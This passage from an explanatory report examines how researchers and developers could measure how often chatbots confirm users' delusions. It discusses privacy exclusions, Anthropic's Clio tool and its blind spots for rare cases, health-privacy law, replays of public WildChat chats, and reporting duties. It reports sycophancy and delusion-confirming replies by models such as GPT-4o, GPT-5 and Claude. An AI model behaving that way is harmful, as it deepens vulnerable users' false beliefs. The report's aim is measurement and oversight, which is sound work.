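None of these outside rates can yet be paired with the launch score of a particular model. Anthropic comes closest, because it audits each Claude model for sycophancy and encouragement of delusion before release. But its 0.076% rate covers several models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled about 62% of the conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 about 22% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 13%. With a separate live rate for each model, Anthropic could check whether the one with the best audit score also had the lowest rate of reality distortion. It would have to account for people choosing different models for different purposes. Applying the same four-level guide to the audit transcripts would also remove a difference in how audit and live conversations are scored.

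In the donated logs, 81.0% of the chats whose model the researchers could identify were with GPT-4o and 11.8% were with GPT-5. GPT-5 had scored 64% lower than GPT-4o on OpenAI's launch test for sycophancy. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5 still showed sycophancy and delusional content, but they had too little data to conclude whether it differed from GPT-4o. More logs of the same kind would not settle this, because many users who moved to GPT-5 would have brought beliefs they had developed with GPT-4o.

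The Danish records are the hardest to relate to any launch score because they contain about one case a month, stop before the release of GPT-5, and depend on clinicians who had no particular reason to note which version of ChatGPT a patient used.

Developers could, however, use donated logs to test a model before release. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues replayed such logs to other models, arguing that existing collections of ordinary chats miss the long conversations and emotional dynamics of vulnerable users. To find out whether the score predicts anything about live use, a developer would still have to apply the same grader to a random sample of its own traffic after release.

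## Privacy limits on checking the estimates

OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania comes from automated classification of conversations. People with clinical training would have to read and label a sample of the same conversations to check it. Clinicians would have to examine the flagged users to learn how many were actually ill, and researchers would have to stay in touch with those users for months to learn what happened to them later.

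Privacy limits some of these steps more than others. Developers can read and label conversations themselves. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small number of Anthropic employees may read conversations for purposes such as enforcing the usage policy or auditing safety systems. Outside researchers don't have this access. Nobody can properly examine a user or follow them over time without the user's consent.

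### Conversations missing from the sample

Privacy choices also affect which conversations a developer counts. Williams and colleagues excluded several kinds of traffic from the replay study, and they caution that their rates best represent "this filtered slice of production traffic". The table lists the main exclusions. Its last two columns are guesses, not findings of the study.

| Left out | Who might be missing | Likely effect on the measured rate of delusion |
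|---|---|---|
| Users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models | Suspicious people, but also many who are merely careful | Unknown |
| Temporary Chats | People who want no record of what they typed | Too low |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | People at work | Too high, as an estimate for all traffic |
| API traffic | Users of other companies' apps that run on OpenAI's models, including companion apps | Perhaps too low |
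| Conversations with attachments | People who upload photographs or documents as evidence | Perhaps too low |

The last exclusion was due to a technical limitation, not a privacy rule, but it could matter especially for delusions. If the woman with the porch light uploaded photos of her notebook, her conversation would be excluded from the sample.

The size of the bias depends on how much more often people in crisis end up in the excluded traffic than everyone else does. For a rare condition:

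measured rate ≈ true rate × (share of people in crisis who stay in the sample ÷ share of other people who stay in it)

Suppose that 1,000 of a million users are in crisis, a true rate of 0.1%. If 40% of them use only private modes, compared with 10% of everyone else, the sample contains 600 people in crisis among about 900,000 users. The measured rate is then 0.067%, a third below the true rate. A larger sample would reduce random error but would not correct this bias.

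If OpenAI's 0.07% estimate had similar exclusions, and if people in crisis chose private modes this much more often, the true rate would be about 0.105%, or 840,000 people instead of 560,000. The estimate could also be too high, because people in a manic episode may be less likely than others to look through privacy settings. If only 5% of people in crisis used private modes, compared with 10% of everyone else, the measured rate in the example would be slightly too high, at 0.106%.

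A change in these habits could be mistaken for a change in mental health. For instance, after a widely reported leak of chat logs, many frightened users might switch to Temporary Chats, and the measured rate would fall even though nobody had recovered.

Williams and colleagues also removed account-linked identifiers from the conversations they kept. This protects users but makes it hard to count how many received delusion-confirming replies. The live rate for GPT-5.4 corresponds to about 36 such replies among roughly 700,000, and without the identifiers nobody can tell whether those replies went to 36 people or a handful.

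Deletion limits follow-up further. Digital Watch's *Anthropic updates Claude’s policy with new data training choices* reports that, under a policy announced in 2025, Anthropic keeps conversations for up to five years if the user allows their use in training. Otherwise, it deletes them within 30 days unless it has flagged them for legal or policy reasons. A delusion that takes two months to develop would therefore be visible from start to finish mainly in users who had allowed training.

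### Analysis without human readers

Developers have built tools that measure usage without anybody reading the chats. In the usage study by Chatterji and colleagues, automated classifiers labelled ChatGPT messages after another program had removed personal information. The researchers validated the classifiers by comparing their labels with human labels on WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users had agreed to publication. The labels covered such things as a message's topic and whether it concerned work, but not psychosis.

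Anthropic's equivalent is Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. A language model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out private details. The tool groups similar answers into clusters and discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Another model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, and a last check removes summaries that still contain private information. Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that its employees get no access to raw conversations through the tool.

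Tamkin and colleagues read 200 conversations, half of them flagged as potentially harmful, and judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate. They also ran the whole system on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they knew. Clio assigned 94% of these to the right broad topic, but only 84% of the chats in a second invented set about troubling subjects. Some of those subjects overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

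These results are good for a map of topics, but they are little evidence of how well the summaries capture delusion. The summaries failed most often on long conversations about several subjects, where the model left out some of the user's requests. If a person spends an afternoon with Claude on recipes and a job application, and mentions the blinking light in between, the summary could easily describe the cooking and omit the light.

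In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic warns against applying the accuracy figures to questions about users' emotional state or Claude's behaviour, which the original tests did not validate. It adds that the tool's descriptions tend to be uncharitable, so mere agreement with a user may appear as "uncritical sycophancy". If a question requires the model to name a problem, it will name one in every conversation. Anthropic therefore advises against using the clusters to estimate how common a harm is, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead.

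The warnings accompany a pilot in which three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the research organisation METR, designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The Oxford group studied how people feel while using Claude. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of the group's questions because it suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

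The outside researchers saw no conversations, and Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the chats. The researchers had first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. OpenAI's classifiers in the usage study could have had the same problem, because the researchers in that study also validated them on WildChat.

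In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats and found that its layered privacy protections could still leak private details. They call for formal mathematical guarantees.

### How minimum group sizes hide rare cases

Suppose one of these samples of 250,000 conversations contains 190 in which Claude badly distorted reality, which matches the 0.076% that Sharma and colleagues found. Clio groups them by topic into 70 about persecution, 45 about grand discoveries, 40 about secret romances and 35 about conscious machines. If the minimum cluster size is 50 conversations, only the persecution cluster meets it, and a reader who relied on that cluster would put the rate at 0.028%. Anthropic also merges clusters that are too small, so the other 120 conversations might end up in a broad category with a harmless-sounding name.

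The minimum number of accounts could exclude even the persecution cluster. If its 70 conversations came from nine people who kept returning to the same theory, the tool would discard the cluster because it had too few users. People in long delusional spirals are therefore among those the tool is most likely to miss.

A simple count does better. If the tool checks whether Claude confirmed a delusion in each conversation and tallies the answers, all 190 appear in the total. But a comparison with Anthropic's pre-release audits requires a rate for each model, and the count for a single model can still fall below the minimum. Claude Opus 4.5 handled about 13% of the conversations in the study by Sharma and colleagues. That share of the 190 would be about 25, which is too few.

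Anthropic plans to raise the minimums substantially in future studies. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for identifying rare behaviour, even when the consequences are serious. Anthropic switches the minimums off for its own safety investigations, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. So the company can look for rare cases, but it cannot show them to outsiders.

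### Health data and the law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company process data about a person's physical or mental health only under one of the exceptions in Article 9, which include the person's explicit consent and, under certain conditions, scientific research. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a customer's online order for pharmacy-only medicines is health data, even though the medicines may be for someone else. By the same reasoning, a flag for possible psychosis on an identifiable account would probably count as health data, even if the classifier is often wrong.

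The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, which gives companies a strong reason to release only totals. Anthropic checks its releases against three criteria from draft European guidelines: the data must not allow anyone to single out a person, link the data to information about that person held elsewhere, or draw a specific conclusion about them. A clinical validation study fails all three because it must take one person's chats, match them with an examination and conclude whether that person was ill, so in practice it needs their consent.

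In the United States, the main health-privacy law, HIPAA, covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. It generally does not cover what people type into a consumer chatbot. HIPAA protects the notes the woman's psychiatrist takes about the porch light, but not a message she sends ChatGPT about it. Other laws may protect the message. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, for example, extends to health information that companies infer about consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that breaks its own privacy promises. HIPAA therefore does not prevent OpenAI from having clinicians label ChatGPT conversations, though a hospital would normally need patients' authorisation to match its records with chat logs.

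Courts can order companies to disclose conversations for other purposes. In the copyright case The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. The duty to keep new logs ended in September, but in November the same judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations. A district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

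If one in 10,000 of those conversations showed signs of psychosis or mania, the set would contain about 2,000 such conversations. But the publishers' lawyers are looking for copied articles, and a protective order restricts what they may do with the logs. The conversations also date from before the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025.

Lawsuits over mental health may produce more relevant evidence. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a California court had coordinated a number of them into a single proceeding, and noted that such cases involve private information that must be handled sensitively in public. The plaintiffs' own logs cannot be used to estimate prevalence, for the same reason that donated logs cannot. Internal records of how often the company's classifiers miss a crisis would be more useful, if the court obtained them and made them public.

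### Whether anyone should read the conversations

Critics of self-reported figures point to the company's incentives. Raicu pairs Steven Adler's warning about selective disclosure with the subtitle of OpenAI's October 2025 post, which announced a large reduction in bad replies. Nobody outside OpenAI can recompute that reduction or the 0.07% figure, so even an honest mistake in either could go unnoticed.

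Developers and privacy advocates reply that reading distressed people's conversations is itself a harm, since users did not write them for an auditor. A woman who already believes that someone is watching her would learn that strangers had in fact read her messages. Others might stop confiding in a chatbot and still not confide in anyone else. Tamkin and colleagues add that reading conversations can expose reviewers to distressing material, and that some users may find even an automated system like Clio invasive.

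Privacy is a good reason not to publish chats, and a reason to limit how many people read them. But it doesn't justify withholding the number of conversations in the sample, the wording of the classifier's instructions or its error rates, because these reveal nothing about any user.

### Public chats in place of private ones

Outside researchers can replay WildChat conversations to a new model instead of using private traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes WildChat as a million conversations, from April 2023 to May 2024, with users who gave their consent in return for free access to OpenAI's models.

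To test forecasts based on WildChat, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of bad behaviour with those in live traffic. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. If the true rate were 5 in 100,000, an error of 2.44× would give an estimate of about 2 or 12, and an error of 1.75× about 3 or 9. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

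That is a useful result for old, public data, but the averages cover many kinds of behaviour. In a related analysis with more models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. An outsider interested only in delusion can't know whether her estimate is among the more accurate.

The small number of cases would also make the estimate imprecise. If GPT-5.4 confirmed delusions as often on WildChat as in live use, 100,000 replies would contain about five cases, and the 95% interval for the rate would run from roughly 2 to 12 in 100,000. Replaying all million conversations would narrow that interval but would not add the long exchanges that WildChat lacks. About two thirds of the conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. People who knew that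 strangers would read their chats may also have withheld their odder suspicions.

Outsiders cannot see a model's private reasoning, which makes some kinds of deception harder to grade. This matters less for delusion, where the grader needs only the conversation and the reply. A bigger limitation is that only OpenAI could measure the 2.44× error, because only it has the live rates. Williams and colleagues note that WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than others because it consists of old ChatGPT conversations, and they encourage other companies to run the same comparison. Sheahan and Carroll would also like developers to check newer public collections against their private data.

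### Donated logs and clinical interviews

People can also donate their own chats, which lets researchers read everything, including conversations that a company would exclude. Moore and colleagues did this with the logs of 19 people who reported harm. To estimate prevalence, researchers would need donors from the whole population of users. A company could invite a random sample of users and use its classifier to compare those who donate with everyone invited. If the classifier flagged 0.07% of the people invited but only 0.035% of those who donated, flagged users were half as likely to take part, and researchers could count each of them twice. They would still need 200,000 donors to get 70 flagged ones.

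Clinical interviews are the only way to learn how often a sign in text reflects an illness. Contacting flagged users is probably the worst way to arrange them, though the most obvious, because an unexpected message from a company about their mental state could frighten them, and some people in a crisis cannot give valid consent.

Researchers could more safely recruit people first and run the classifier afterwards. For example, 500 patients at a psychiatric clinic could agree to share their chats and see a clinician who does not know the classifier's results. If 50 had current psychotic symptoms and the classifier flagged 40 of those, its sensitivity would be 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points. Estimating the false-alarm rate would require a separate sample, because patients at a clinic write about symptoms more often than the public does. With the patients' continued consent, the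 clinicians could see them again six months later.

Companies can ask users for consent to link their chats to other information, and some already do so outside clinical research. Anthropic tells participants in its interview studies that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude, and may analyse the answers of people who take part more than once to see how their views change.

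### Auditors and published error rates

A company could let a few vetted clinicians read conversations on its premises and publish only the totals. In the earlier worked example, reading the chats of 1,000 flagged users was enough to estimate the classifier's precision to within three percentage points. Those users would be about one in 560 of the weekly total implied by OpenAI's estimate. Cases the classifier missed would still be much harder to count.

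Anthropic's pilot is a partial precedent. Its contracts let the company review the outside groups' work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but not block inconvenient findings. Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results, and they could not. Their audit tested whether the data exposed anybody, whereas an audit of a delusion estimate would have to test whether the figure was right.

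OpenAI could make checking easier by publishing its psychosis classifier, as it did with the prompts for its classifiers of emotional use. Anybody could then run it on WildChat, whose conversations are already public, and read every one it flagged. A classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000 would produce about 100 false alarms among WildChat's million conversations, few enough for two people to read in a week or so. The resulting error rate would be per conversation instead of per user and would come from old, mostly casual chats, so nobody could use it directly in OpenAI's estimate. But if outsiders found 1,000 false alarms where the company's error rate implied 100, they would have good reason to doubt the company's figure.

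The EU's Digital Services Act may also give researchers a legal way to obtain chatbot data. It lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines, but it applies to a chatbot only if the European Commission designates it as one of these.

### Reporting duties

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including serious harm to a person's health. A hospital admission for psychosis could qualify if someone traced it to a model. But each report covers a single case, and no developer has to state how many of its users show signs of delusion.

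California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, comes closer to requiring a regular count. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The law defines a companion chatbot by its human-like responses and its capacity to meet a user's social needs, so companies may dispute whether the definition covers general assistants.

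The count will be hard to interpret even for suicide. If a company reports 100,000 referrals one year and 200,000 the next, it may have gained users, lowered its threshold for showing a helpline number, or seen more people in danger. The reporting duty does not cover delusions, so the report will not include a woman who has stayed awake for three nights looking for messages in a porch light unless she also mentions suicide.
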